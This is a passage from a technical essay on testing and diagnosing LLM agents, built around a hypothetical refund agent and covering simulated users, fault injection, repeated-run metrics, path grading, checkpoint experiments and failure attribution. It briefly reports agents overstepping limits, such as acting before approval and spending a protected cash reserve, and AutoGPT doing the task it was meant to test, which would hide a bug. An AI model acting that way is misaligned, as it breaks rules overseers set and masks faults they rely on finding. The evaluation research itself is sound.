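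*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the other comparison, suggests that the error depends on task difficulty. It used 18 retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, set by how often a GPT-4o agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. On the tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, the agent succeeded in only 39.0% of runs with people in the United States. On the tasks where it had failed all five simulated runs, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. Some of this second gap may be chance, since an agent with a 30% chance of success will fail five times in a row about one time in six. This kind of chance explains the drop from 60% to 39% less well, though that result comes from only three tasks.

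These errors were almost invisible in the overall averages. The six levels were evenly spaced from 0% to 100%, so the average with simulated customers was 50% by design, while the average with Americans was 45.2%. The agent also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), a difference that testing with a single simulated customer would never reveal.

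The people in both studies were playing a role and had no real problem to solve, so real customers may differ even more from simulated ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated customers for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The shop might ask a few dozen staff to try to get refunds from the agent before customers use it.

### Injecting faults

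Real tools sometimes time out or return old data. Fault injection deliberately causes such problems to see how the agent copes. Thinkingbox's results suggest this is worthwhile, since in an average of 80% of failed runs the agent had not recovered from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful search. Runs were checked for this kind of failure first, so any run that had it was counted in this group even if it also had other faults, but the share is still very large.

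One useful fault to simulate for the refund agent is a payment service that pays the money and then times out before confirming it. An agent that reads the payment record will find the refund, but one that tries again may pay twice. Some payment systems detect repeated requests and ignore them, so the tester has to find out what the shop's real system does and copy it. Otherwise the test will fail agents for harmless retries or pass agents whose retries would issue a second refund.

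The tester can also introduce faults into the information the agent receives. They might leave an old policy page with a 60-day limit next to the current one, or delay a reply the agent is waiting for. In one *BizAgentBench* task, the agent must book a delivery before the warehouse has confirmed the goods. If it waits for the confirmation, the booking window closes and the agent misses the deadline.

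When an injected fault does no damage, the tester needs to know why. *Maat* (2026), which describes a system for checking the work that agents hand to one another, lists several possible reasons. The test may never have created the fault, an earlier check may have stopped the run, or the agent may have noticed and corrected the problem. The agent deserves credit only in the last case. For example, if the refund agent never reaches the payment step, a timeout in the payment service doesn't test how the agent handles timeouts.

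*CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as office colleagues, applies the same idea to every check. A failed check counts against the agent only if the run put the agent in the situation being tested and the agent could have known what was expected and done it. The check must also distinguish right behaviour from wrong, and the saved records must be enough to show whether the agent failed.

### Running the test repeatedly

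An agent may complete a refund once and fail the next time from the same starting state. Suppose its probability of success on a task is $\theta$ and the runs are independent. Testers use two measures for $k$ runs:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-\theta)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \theta^k$$

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability $\theta = 0.9$, pass@20 is almost 1 and pass^20 is about 0.12. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several answers and keep the one that works. Pass^k is the relevant measure for an agent that pays a shop's refunds, because the shop can't choose the best of several attempts.

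Li, Ko and colleagues ran each of the 507 tasks 20 times for every model. The simulated customer's wording varied between runs, so the results cover a range of conversations.

| Model | Single run (pass@1) | At least one of 20 (pass@20) | All 20 (pass^20) | Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 128 |
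| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% | 38 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same success rate on a single run, but Claude Opus 5 had nearly twice as many tasks that it passed on every run. It also failed 106 tasks on every run, compared with 45 for GPT-5.4, so its failures were more concentrated in certain tasks. A shop can deal with concentrated failures more easily because it can send those cases to staff. It can't do this when the agent gets one ordinary refund in five wrong and nobody can tell in advance which one.

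The pass^20 column is an estimate. If a task succeeded in $C$ of $N$ runs, the researchers used $(C/N)^k$ and averaged this over all tasks. A task with 19 successes in 20 therefore scores 0.36 instead of zero, which is why the column can exceed the share of tasks that a model passed every time. An alternative without this upward bias is

$$\binom{C}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

which is the fraction of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. The researchers avoided it because it gives zero to every task with fewer than $k$ successes and so barely distinguishes the weaker models. A shop deciding on a release should prefer the stricter count.

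### Grading the final state and the path

Thinkingbox grades mainly by final state. After each run, a program compares the database with the expected one and fails the run if anything is wrong, missing or extra. For the kettle, the expected database has one new refund of $40, a closed case, and no change to any other customer's records. A database comparison doesn't cover what the agent told the customer, so 30 of the tasks also have yes-or-no criteria for the final message.

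This comparison catches many failures that easier checks miss. Among 79,853 failed runs, 81% ended normally after the agent had used at least one tool that changes records, and in 67% the last tool reply also contained no error. A tester who looked only for a completed conversation and a payment call would have passed many of these runs. The comparison found wrong values in 78% of the failures and unwanted extra changes in 43%.

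Customers' judgments of whether a run succeeded often differ from the database check. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the people who played the customer considered 70.6% of the officially failed runs successful, and 33% of the officially successful ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. Either the customer's judgment or the official result could be wrong, since a customer may not notice that money went to the wrong card, and later audits found errors in the benchmark's tasks and scoring.

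Final-state grading also misses a breach that the agent later repairs. Zhao and colleagues therefore require three things of a run:

$$\text{Success} = G \wedge P \wedge F$$

The agent must reach the goal ($G$), follow the required process ($P$) and leave protected records alone ($F$). In one example, an account holds $60 and must never fall below $20. An agent that pays out all $60 breaks the rule even if a later refund restores the balance, but checking only the closing balance would not reveal this.

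Qwen3.8-27B reached the goal in 42.0% of its 150 runs but met all three requirements in only 32.7%. The difference is 14 runs, or 22% of those that reached the goal. In eight of the 14, the agent tried to act before it had approval and the system refused, so the breach did no damage. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had five such runs, and in four of them it spent part of a cash reserve and later restored it. Claude Opus 5 had none, though it attempted each task only once.

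Cao and colleagues found breaches in a larger share of apparent successes, but they used different tasks and relied mostly on a language model to identify breaches. Zhao and colleagues used programs that check fixed conditions, which give more repeatable results but can find only breaches defined in advance.

Path checks require the environment's state at the time of each action. *Governance at the Boundary* (2026), a benchmark of bank-compliance tasks, replays the agent's tool calls in a fresh copy of the environment and tests each rule at each call. Some of its rules require one action before another. Others forbid an action under some condition. For the refund agent, such a rule could forbid paying a refund when an earlier one exists.

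### Having agents run the tests

All this preparation takes time, and Ahmed and colleagues tried to automate it. Their system, SpecOps, tests other agents in four phases, with different specialised agents for each. In the first phase, one agent writes the test and another looks for flaws in it. In one example, the agent under test had to email someone sales projections, and the second agent noticed that no projections existed and added them to the setup. In the second phase, SpecOps creates the files and messages. In the third, another agent operates the tested agent with keyboard and mouse while recording the screen. In the last phase, one agent collects evidence, for instance from the "sent" folder, and another decides whether there was a bug.

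The researchers tried SpecOps on five existing products with 99 tests, covering email, files and questions about staff policy. They compared it with two simpler methods, one in which a language model wrote a complete test script in advance and one in which the general-purpose agent AutoGPT did all the testing.

| | SpecOps | Scripts | AutoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in which the tested agent received its instructions | 100% | 49.5% | 11.1% |
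| Real bugs reported | 164 | 13 | 0 |
| False alarms | 15 | 58 | 0 |
| Bugs that occurred but went unreported | 26 | 31 | 11 |

About 92% of SpecOps's reports were correct, and it found 86% of the bugs that occurred in its tests. The 86% figure excludes bugs that the tests never triggered. SpecOps ran only one test per feature, so it could not measure pass^k reliability.

Much of the multi-agent system's advantage came from getting the tests to run. The scripts crashed when the tested agent did something unexpected. AutoGPT sometimes took over the task it was supposed to be testing. When one product failed to back up a folder, AutoGPT tried to make the backup itself, which would have hidden the bug. Giving each agent one narrow job prevented this confusion of roles.

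To test SpecOps, an automated tester, researchers caused 20 setup failures, such as a lost internet connection or a full disk. SpecOps retried, then stopped and attributed the failures to the environment instead of reporting a bug in the product. The average test cost about $0.73 and took under eight minutes.

### Comparing simulated robots with real ones

Robotics offers better evidence on simulation because researchers can run the same controller on the same task in simulation and in the real world. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) argues that such paired tests are necessary because a simulator that looks realistic may still predict real performance poorly. Researchers usually compare the two sets of scores using Pearson's correlation coefficient $r$, which is 1 when simulated and real scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when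 they have no linear relationship.

Correlations between simulated and real task success are often high. *Tacinf* (2026) lists four other recent comparisons with values from 0.83 to 0.967. But $r$ does not measure whether the two sets of scores are equal. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every controller did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. One controller put an object into a bin in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones. The real bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot tended to push it out of place. *DreamFAR* (2026), which uses a simulator learned from data, also found that simulated scores were too high, with a correlation of 0.71 over only six points.

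Simulation can also underestimate real performance. In *X2Real* (2026), a controller placed a spoon in a bowl in every real attempt but in only 80% of simulated ones. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.96 for general handling tasks but fell to 0.74 when the researchers included three precision tasks, on which the controller did badly in simulation.

Because absolute scores are unreliable, researchers also check whether simulation ranks controllers in the right order. *SimFoundry* (2026) measures this with mean maximum rank violation. For each controller, this measure takes the largest difference in real scores between it and any controller that simulation wrongly ranks above or below it, then averages these differences over all controllers. Misordering two controllers therefore matters more when their real scores are further apart. *SO-101 Bench* found that comparisons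 between controllers carried over to real robots. Similarly, a shop might trust its sandbox to choose between two versions of the refund agent without expecting a 90% success rate there to hold with customers.

Simulation may predict safety failures less well than it predicts task success. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared three controllers in four settings, in simulation and on a physical robot. Task success in simulation correlated strongly with task success on the robot ($r = 0.91$), but safety violation rates showed almost no correlation ($r = 0.09$). Twelve pairs of results are too few for a precise estimate, though the contrast is hard to dismiss. The simulator did reproduce one violation in detail, with a controller knocking over an object before opening a drawer, as it did on the real robot. A simulated test can therefore expose a dangerous behavior even when it gives no useful estimate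 of how often that behavior will cause problems.

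## Finding where an agent fails with checkpoints and controlled changes

After a few hundred runs in a simulated shop, the refund agent's tester has many failures and probably a theory, such as "it can't apply the refund policy." A failed run supports that theory only if the agent got as far as applying the policy. If it opened the wrong customer's account, it never got to judge the right order. The cause of a failure is harder to identify in longer tasks. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), which covers more than 3,100 trajectories, found that early planning errors carry through into later actions and that the mix of failure types changes as tasks get longer.

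### Exposure and the gating checkpoint

Shao and colleagues use a condition they call exposure to separate the two kinds of failure. A run reaches exposure when the agent first has the information or state it needs to use the ability under study. The checkpoint that records this moment is the gating checkpoint, or gate. As with any checkpoint, evidence for it must appear in the trajectory.

They report three figures together: the share of all runs that succeed, the share that reach the gate, and the share of those that go on to succeed. If $S$ is success, $E$ is exposure, and no run can succeed without passing the gate, then

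$$\Pr(S) = \Pr(E) \times \Pr(S \mid E)$$

Suppose the shop runs two versions of its agent 100 times each to measure how well they apply the refund policy. The gate is the point at which the agent has received both the right order's details and the current policy.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that end in a correct result | 54 of 100 | 54 of 100 |
| Runs that reach the gate | 60 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
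| Success among runs that reach the gate | 54 of 60 (90%) | 54 of 96 (56%) |

The two versions have the same overall score but need different repairs. Of Version A's 46 failed runs, 40 failed before the gate, so its developer should look at how it finds customers and orders. Of Version B's 46 failed runs, 42 failed after the gate. Those 42 could have failed at the policy check, the payment or the final email, and a second gate at the policy decision would help to separate them.

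Version A's 90% success rate covers only the 60 runs that passed the gate, which may have been the easier cases. If the other 40 mostly involved customers with vague complaints, the agent might also do worse on their refunds, even after finding the order. Fixing the search would then raise overall success, but not to 90%. A stage test that starts at the gate would avoid this selection bias, but it would start from a state the tester prepared rather than one the agent reached itself.

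The gate also has to be strict enough to show that the agent found the evidence it needed. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) studies agents that answer difficult questions from a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. On average, about six documents bear on each question, but only about three contain enough to work out the answer. The study uses the stricter set to decide whether a wrong answer was a failure to use evidence, since an agent that had found only loosely related documents lacked the evidence to answer. For the refund agent, a gate that accepts any page about returns would be too weak if the 30-day limit is on a different page.

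Sometimes most failures do occur after the checkpoint. In *MERRIN* (2026), a test of web research with text, images and other media, a search agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 40.1% of questions correctly. Adding the right sources to its search results raised this by 3.3 percentage points, and removing the other results added 2.1 more. With perfect evidence, it answered 47.7% correctly. Better searching could therefore improve this agent's score by fewer than eight points, so its developers would do better to work on how it reasons about what it finds.

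### Four families of security tasks

Shao and colleagues tried the method on four families of computer-security tasks in isolated networks. The first tests whether an agent can find a secret value early and use it later. The second tests the same ability under tighter control. The third tests whether the agent changes strategy when its first choice fails, and the fourth tests how it responds to an ambiguous result.

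Most of the evidence comes from the second family. The agent has to find a randomly generated piece of information, work through a fixed sequence of actions, and then use the information to get the final result. The only intended difference between the three versions is the length of the sequence, which is 2, 8 or 20 actions. Ten checkpoints mark the agent's progress from first discovering a service to getting the final result. The agent passes the third checkpoint, the gate, when the exact information appears in the trajectory, and the eighth when it reuses that information correctly.

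Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that looked forgetful, succeeded in 5 of its first 15 runs, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 15. Flash reached the gate in only six runs and completed five of those, so nine of its ten failures came before it had anything to remember. It reached the gate in four of five runs at the longest length, but in only one of five at each shorter length. The sequence whose length varies comes after the gate, so its length can't explain this difference, and such differences mean little with five runs per version.

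The other three families show how a test can miss its own target:

- In the first family, Flash succeeded in four of five short tasks and two of five long ones, which looks like forgetting. All five long runs had found the secret, but the long version also required the agent to find an extra route, and only two did. Both of those runs then used the secret correctly.
- In the third family, both models succeeded in all 30 runs, so the test couldn't distinguish between them.
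- The fourth family was meant to compare what agents do when a second attempt succeeds with what they do when it is ambiguous again. In 20 runs, no agent ever got a second ambiguous result, because the agents generally switched to another approach after the first.

A shop could easily make the last mistake by writing a test for two payment timeouts in a row. It would learn nothing from the test because the agent passes the case to staff after the first timeout.

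### Rescue and placebo runs

Checkpoints show where a run stopped but not why. To test an explanation, Shao and colleagues change one thing and see whether more runs reach the gate.

In their first attempt, they planned to remind the agent of the information just before it had to reuse it. Both runs got far enough to receive their message in only two of five pairs, and all four of those runs succeeded, with or without the reminder. The attempt didn't work because the reminder came too late to affect most of the failures.

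They then read the failed trajectories and noticed that Flash kept trying to get into one service on the network when the information was available through another. This suggested that the agent had confused the types of service. To test the idea, they ran each task instance, or seed, in three ways:

- In the baseline run, the agent gets no extra message.
- In the rescue run, it gets a message that explains which type each service is. The message doesn't say where the information is or what to do with it.
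- In the placebo run, it gets a message with the same number of lines and bytes but no useful guidance.

The rescue and placebo messages both arrive after the agent's second completed command. Any interruption might change an agent's behaviour, for example by making it stop and reconsider, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the information in the rescue message.

The refund agent's suspected obstacle might be that it searches by name and picks the first match. The rescue message could be "Several customers may share a name, but each email address belongs to one account." The placebo could be a sentence of the same length about the shop's opening hours. The rescue message must not name the right account, or the agent would skip the work being tested.

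The main experiment used 92 new seeds and the version with eight intermediate actions, for a total of 276 runs. A fault in the test software cut seven runs short, including five placebo runs, and left 87 complete pairs of rescue and placebo runs. The agent reached the gate in 83 rescue runs (95.4%) and 57 placebo runs (65.5%).

Since each pair shares a seed, the researchers used McNemar's test, which looks only at pairs with different results. There were 32 of these. In 29 only the rescue run reached the gate, and in 3 only the placebo run did. If the message made no difference, each of the 32 would be a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be

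$$p = \frac{2}{2^{32}} \sum_{i=0}^{3} \binom{32}{i} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{-6}$$

The result would be about as strong if all five missing placebo runs had reached the gate, and stronger if none had.

This experiment also helps with the worry about easier cases. The rescue message brought many runs through the gate that would otherwise have missed it. If those runs had been harder cases, success after the gate should have dropped. Of the runs that reached the gate, 86 of 88 succeeded with the rescue message, compared with 56 of 57 with the placebo and 63 of 65 at baseline. Finding the information was therefore most of the problem for Flash on this task.

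Small trials can mislead. In a five-seed pilot, the agent reached the gate in four placebo runs but only two baseline runs, which suggested that any message helped. In the main experiment the difference reversed, with 64.7% for placebo and 72.9% for baseline.

### The same help on a newer model

Shao and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.7 Flash, using the same seeds, messages and limits. They decided how to analyze the results before seeing any of them.

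| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the gate, rescue | 83 of 87 (95.4%) | 72 of 91 (79.1%) |
| Reached the gate, placebo | 57 of 87 (65.5%) | 90 of 91 (98.9%) |
| Completed the task, rescue | 82 of 87 (94.3%) | 28 of 91 (30.8%) |
| Completed the task, placebo | 56 of 87 (64.4%) | 40 of 91 (44.0%) |
| Success after the gate, all three kinds of run | 205 of 210 (97.6%) | 90 of 249 (36.1%) |

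The message that had helped the older model made the newer one less likely to reach the gate. Of the 20 pairs with different results, 19 favoured the placebo ($p \approx 0.00004$). The newer model also completed more tasks with the placebo, but chance could explain that difference ($p = 0.08$).

The newer model also failed at a different step. With the placebo, it almost always found the information but then usually failed to finish. A developer still relying on the old diagnosis would be trying to improve a search that already worked, using a message that did harm.

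The study does not establish why the message backfired or what went wrong after the gate. One possible cause is that the researchers kept the older model's limits of 90 commands, 120 model turns, and 1,024 tokens (word fragments) per reply. A model that writes longer replies might hit the token limit. Nobody has tested this, but it would be a sensible next experiment because a limit in the harness needs a different fix from a weakness in the model.

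Other evidence also suggests that the effect of help depends on the model. *LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) gave agents perfect assistance in three simple games: shortening a list, searching a tree and crossing a grid. At every turn the agent could receive the next step of an optimal plan, an exact statement of its current situation, or that statement in place of its whole history. Among Qwen3 models, removing the history helped those with 4 and 8 billion parameters but hurt those with 14 and 32 billion. The effect also depended on the game, with the largest benefit in the list game and a loss on the grid. The games are small, the models are fairly old, and the comparison was with unaided runs instead of a placebo.

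Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes an agent for long tasks that, when running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to finish too early as it neared its context limit. The developers fixed this by having the harness clear the context periodically. Claude Opus 4.5 did not finish early in this way, so the resets became "dead weight".

Removing help from an agent can be as informative as adding it. An engineer at Anthropic who wanted to simplify a harness for building applications first cut many parts at once. The results got worse, and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. With Claude Opus 4.6, the harness no longer needed to divide the work into short stretches with one feature each, but it still needed a separate planning agent, because the applications had fewer features without one. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering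 for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company more recently removed over 80% of the standing instructions in its coding agent, Claude Code, for models such as Claude Opus 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests.

A diagnosis therefore applies to a particular model, harness and task, and changing any of them can make it out of date. When the shop changes models, it should rerun the baseline, rescue and placebo comparison for every special instruction it has added to the refund agent, using the old messages and seeds. If it rewrites the message at the same time, it won't know whether the model or the wording changed the result.

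### When a fix works for the wrong reason

A successful rescue is good evidence that the message removed some obstacle, but perhaps not the one the tester had in mind. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, studied a similar problem in simulated gene networks. An AI agent had to experiment on a network of 20 genes, name one hidden fault, and propose a change to restore normal behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 networks in one set but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. A change downstream of a fault can cancel its effect without correcting the fault itself.

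The same thing can happen in the shop. Suppose the order search lists the oldest purchases first, and the agent keeps refunding last year's purchases instead of recent ones. Telling the agent to confirm the order number with the customer would prevent most of these errors. The shop might then conclude that the agent was careless, leave the search as it is, and run into the same problem when it builds an agent for exchanges.

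Gogleva and colleagues found that agents made the right diagnosis 71% of the time when they had adjusted the faulty component both up and down, but only 4% of the time when they had adjusted it in one direction. This doesn't prove that two-way testing caused the success, since an agent that already suspected the right component may have tested it more thoroughly. But the shop can easily try the same approach. It can sort the search results newest first and see whether wrong refunds fall, then add more old orders for similar kettles and see whether wrong refunds rise.

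Writing down in advance what each explanation predicts also helps. In one study, seven models received complete records of experiments and had to choose which of two causes was right. They chose correctly 88–100% of the time when the records included the result that each cause predicted for every experiment, but only 51–74% of the time when they had to work out the predictions themselves. For the refund agent, the explanation "it can't find the right order" predicts that a rescue message about searching will bring more runs to the gate and leave the success rate after the gate roughly unchanged. If more runs reach the gate but most of them then fail, the explanation was at best incomplete.

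### How far apart the checks can be

Checking every stage is not always practical, especially if a person has to do it. An alternative is to run the agent many more times and infer from the final results which early stage is weak. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) proves a limit on this approach for multi-stage processes, including factory lines and chains of reasoning.

Take two hypotheses about one stage: it works properly, or it has a fault. Just after that stage, the two produce different distributions of states. Let $\Delta^2$ be the distance between these distributions, measured by the χ²-divergence, which is zero when they are identical. Later stages blur the difference, because a good and a bad state can both lead to the same next state. If each stage preserves at most a fraction $\eta$ of the distance, then after $d$ stages without an inspection at most $\eta^d \Delta^2$ is left.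 To distinguish the hypotheses, a tester needs at least

$$n \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\eta^{d} \, \Delta^2}$$

runs, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable total error, meaning the probability of a false alarm plus the probability of a missed fault. Solving for $d$ gives the critical horizon, the greatest distance at which $n$ runs could be enough:

$$H_{\text{crit}}(\varepsilon) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2) - 2\ln(1-\varepsilon)}{\ln(1/\eta)}\right\}$$

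Since $\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ is negative, the second term lengthens the horizon, so a tester who tolerates more error can look further back. The formula gives only a necessary condition, and a stage within the horizon may still need more than $n$ runs.

Suppose a task has 20 stages, each stage preserves at most half of the distance, $\Delta^2$ is 0.2, and the tester accepts a total error of 0.1. With 300 runs, the horizon is about 6.2, so the tester can look back over six whole stages. Doubling the runs adds one stage, and looking back over all 20 would take at least 4.2 million runs.

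Inspections are much cheaper, because each one gives the tester a nearer result to work from. With $H$ stages, the minimum number of intermediate inspections is

$$m \ge \left\lceil \frac{H}{H_{\text{crit}}} \right\rceil - 1$$

For 20 stages and a horizon of 6, this is $\lceil 3.33 \rceil - 1 = 3$. Placing the three inspections after stages 5, 10 and 15 leaves no stretch longer than five stages. Two inspections would leave at least one stretch of seven or more stages, which exceeds the horizon.

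Even spacing is best when every stage blurs the difference equally. Otherwise, the tester adds up $\ln(1/\eta)$ stage by stage and places each inspection as late as possible before the sum exceeds the numerator of the horizon formula. In one of Emadi's examples, a customer has 50 contacts with a company, and the early contacts blur the difference far more than the later ones, so the single inspection belongs after contact 16 rather than halfway through.

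Repeating the same case many times helps less than it seems, because runs from one starting point tend to fail together. If the correlation between their results is $\rho$, then $W$ runs are worth only

$$W_{\text{eff}} = \frac{W}{1 + (W-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. On school mathematics problems, Emadi found a correlation of about 0.49 between a language model's attempts at the same problem, and 16 attempts were worth about 2.2 independent ones. For finding a weak stage, the shop would learn more from 100 different refund requests than from the kettle case 100 times.

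The theory has not been tested on agents that use tools. Emadi checked the loss of information, the horizon and the spacing of inspections only on simulated chains of abstract states. In one simulation, the formula predicted a horizon of about 26 stages, and accuracy fell to chance at about 23. In another, with 20 stages and three inspections, even spacing gave a worst-case error of 0.41, compared with 0.69 to 0.77 for three other arrangements. The experiments with language models covered only mathematical reasoning and tested other parts of the theory, such as the correlation between attempts.

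Several of its assumptions are doubtful for the refund agent. The theory requires a description of each state that contains everything relevant to the next one, and for a language model that description may have to include the whole conversation. It also assumes that runs are independent and that the fault is in one known stage, with all other stages unchanged. A shop usually doesn't know which stage to suspect, and its agent may have several faults. Finally, the theory assumes that every stage makes the effect of the fault harder to detect. If the agent opens the wrong account and nothing later corrects this, the run fails every time, and checking the final result gives as much information about the error as an early check would.

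The formula's numbers are therefore of little use to the shop, which also has no good estimate of $\eta$. The shop can check after every stage, since there are only five and a program can query the database with almost no effort. Spacing the checks matters more when an agent works for hours on a report or a piece of software and each inspection might take an expert half an hour. A few reviews spread through such work are a better starting point than several close together at the end, with extra reviews after any stage where good and bad work soon become hard to tell apart.

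## Finding the faulty step from execution logs

The refund agent's tester can tell from a missed checkpoint which stage of a run went wrong, but that stage may contain dozens of actions. Someone still has to read the log and decide which action was at fault. Researchers call this failure attribution, and many now use a language model, called a judge, to do it. Most of their work is on teams of agents, so the judge usually has to identify both the responsible agent and the faulty step.

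### Two definitions of the faulty step

The usual definition comes from Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025. Take a failed run, replace one mistaken action with a correct one, and let the run continue from there. If it now succeeds, the mistake was a decisive error. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write this as

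$$i^* = \min\{\, i : Z(\tilde{\tau}^{(i)}) = 0 \,\}$$

where $\tilde{\tau}^{(i)}$ is the run with step $i$ corrected, and $Z$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the first step after which failure is inevitable:

$$t^* = \min\{\, t : \text{every feasible continuation after step } t \text{ fails} \,\}$$

If one agent makes up a fact and a second agent that is supposed to verify facts lets it through, the second agent is blamed, because the system could still have recovered until then.

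The two definitions can pick different steps in the same run:

| Step | What the refund agent does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for the customer by name, finds two accounts and picks the wrong one |
| 2 | Opens a kettle order on that account |
| 3 | Reads the policy and approves $40 |
| 4 | Starts the payment. The payment tool shows the account's email address and asks the agent to compare it with the customer's. They differ, but the agent confirms and the money goes out |
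| 5 | Tells the customer that her refund is on its way |

This run would have succeeded if the agent had done step 1 correctly, or if it had noticed the mismatch at step 4 and gone back. Under the Who&When definition, the faulty step is the earlier of the two, step 1. Chen and colleagues' definition gives step 4, because the email comparison could still have exposed the mistake there. After step 4 a stranger has the money, and the run can't succeed if the shop can't get it back.

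The first answer leads the developer to the customer search and the second to the confirmation. Both need work, because a better search prevents this particular mistake and a better confirmation also catches wrong accounts that the agent picks for other reasons.

The Who&When definition does not identify a decisive error in every failed run. The agent might also misread the policy, so that it would approve $30 instead of $40 whichever order it opened. Correcting only the account or only the amount would then leave the other wrong, so the run would have no decisive error. The other definition always identifies a step in a failed run, since nothing can follow the last step, but which step it identifies depends on what counts as a feasible continuation. For example, step 4 was not the point of no return if staff can recall a payment the next day.

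### The first benchmark

The Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. In 126 of the runs, which average 8.7 steps, an algorithm assembled the team of agents. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team, and average 51.6 steps. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step for each failure. Each spent about 23 to 31 hours and was uncertain about 15–30% of the labels. They judged what a correction would have changed without rerunning the systems, so the labels are estimates.

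The study tried three ways of using a judge:

- **All at once.** The judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The judge reads from the beginning, decides after each step whether the decisive error has just occurred, and stops at the first "yes". It cannot see whether a later step put the mistake right.
- **Binary search.** The judge decides which half of the log contains the error, then halves that part, and so on. This takes about seven decisions for a log of 130 steps, but one wrong decision discards the right answer for good.

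The best results in 2025 were 53.5% for the responsible agent and 14.2% for the step. They are now well out of date. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, reran the three methods on all 184 runs with newer models and compared them with their own system, DeFA. These are the results with the model GLM-5.2:

| Method | Right agent | Right step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
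| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

With a newer model, binary search alone found more than twice as many faulty steps as the best method of 2025, and DeFA added another 21 percentage points. DeFA's lead nearly disappears in the last column, but most of these runs are so short that a window of seven steps covers most of the log. The column is therefore weak evidence that any method will do if a person checks the neighbouring steps, especially in long runs, where help is most useful.

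### Following an error through the run

A judge that reads a log from top to bottom sees the same mistake many times. In the refund run, the wrong account appears in the search, the order and the payment. Error-propagation methods are designed to separate the step that introduced the mistake from later steps that only repeat it.

Liao and colleagues' system, EMFA, finds the step where the failure becomes visible, such as a wrong final answer, and records which earlier steps each step took information from. It follows these links backwards from the failure and drops every step that did not contribute to it. A language model then goes through the remaining steps in order and notes where an error enters, spreads, changes or gets corrected. In the refund run, the links would lead from the payment back to the account, and from the account to the name search.

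EMFA also looks for loops, in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. A loop can make a run fail without passing on any wrong information, so tracing information would miss it. Each of the two searches proposes up to two candidates. The judge then assesses whether a small repair to each candidate would have prevented the failure, again without rerunning anything.

On Who&When, EMFA identified the right step in 32.8% of the hand-designed team's runs and 50.0% of the runs by algorithm-generated teams. It identified the right agent in 74.1% and 66.7%, respectively. It used GPT-4o, an old model, and was not given the correct answers to the tasks. On the hand-designed team, it beat the best earlier method by 3.45 percentage points, or two runs out of 58, which could easily be luck. Removing parts of the system gives better evidence that tracing helps. Without the search for spreading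 errors, step accuracy fell to 1.7% for the hand-designed team and 13.5% for the algorithm-generated teams. Without the search for loops, it fell to 31.0% and 33.3%, so that search helped mainly with the algorithm-generated teams.

DeFA works in a similar way, but it also links each tool request to its result and each delegated job to the agent that carried it out. It cuts long logs into segments and reads each one in full alongside summaries of the rest. In one run, the agents had to count the films that two top-ten lists had in common. They retrieved the right table at step 12, compared the lists at step 16 and answered five at step 19, but the correct answer was six. DeFA traced the answer back and found that the table included the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, but the agent at step 16 had left it out. It identified step 16 as the faulty step, as the experts had.

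Deng and colleagues also tested whether the diagnoses were useful by passing them to a system that writes instructions for agents based on past runs. The agents' accuracy on later tasks was 6–15 percentage points higher than with the system's usual procedure. A diagnosis can evidently help even when the method that produced it often misses the exact step.

Tracing takes many model calls, and the computation required grows with the length of the log. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) reduce it by using fixed rules to select the steps connected to the final result, for instance through a handoff between agents or a repeated number. A model then reads these steps in a single call. They tested this method on Who&When and on LongRCA, a collection of 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps. In the four main comparisons, CoLFA was about 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative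 and used 66–90% less text.

### Recording what the agent saw

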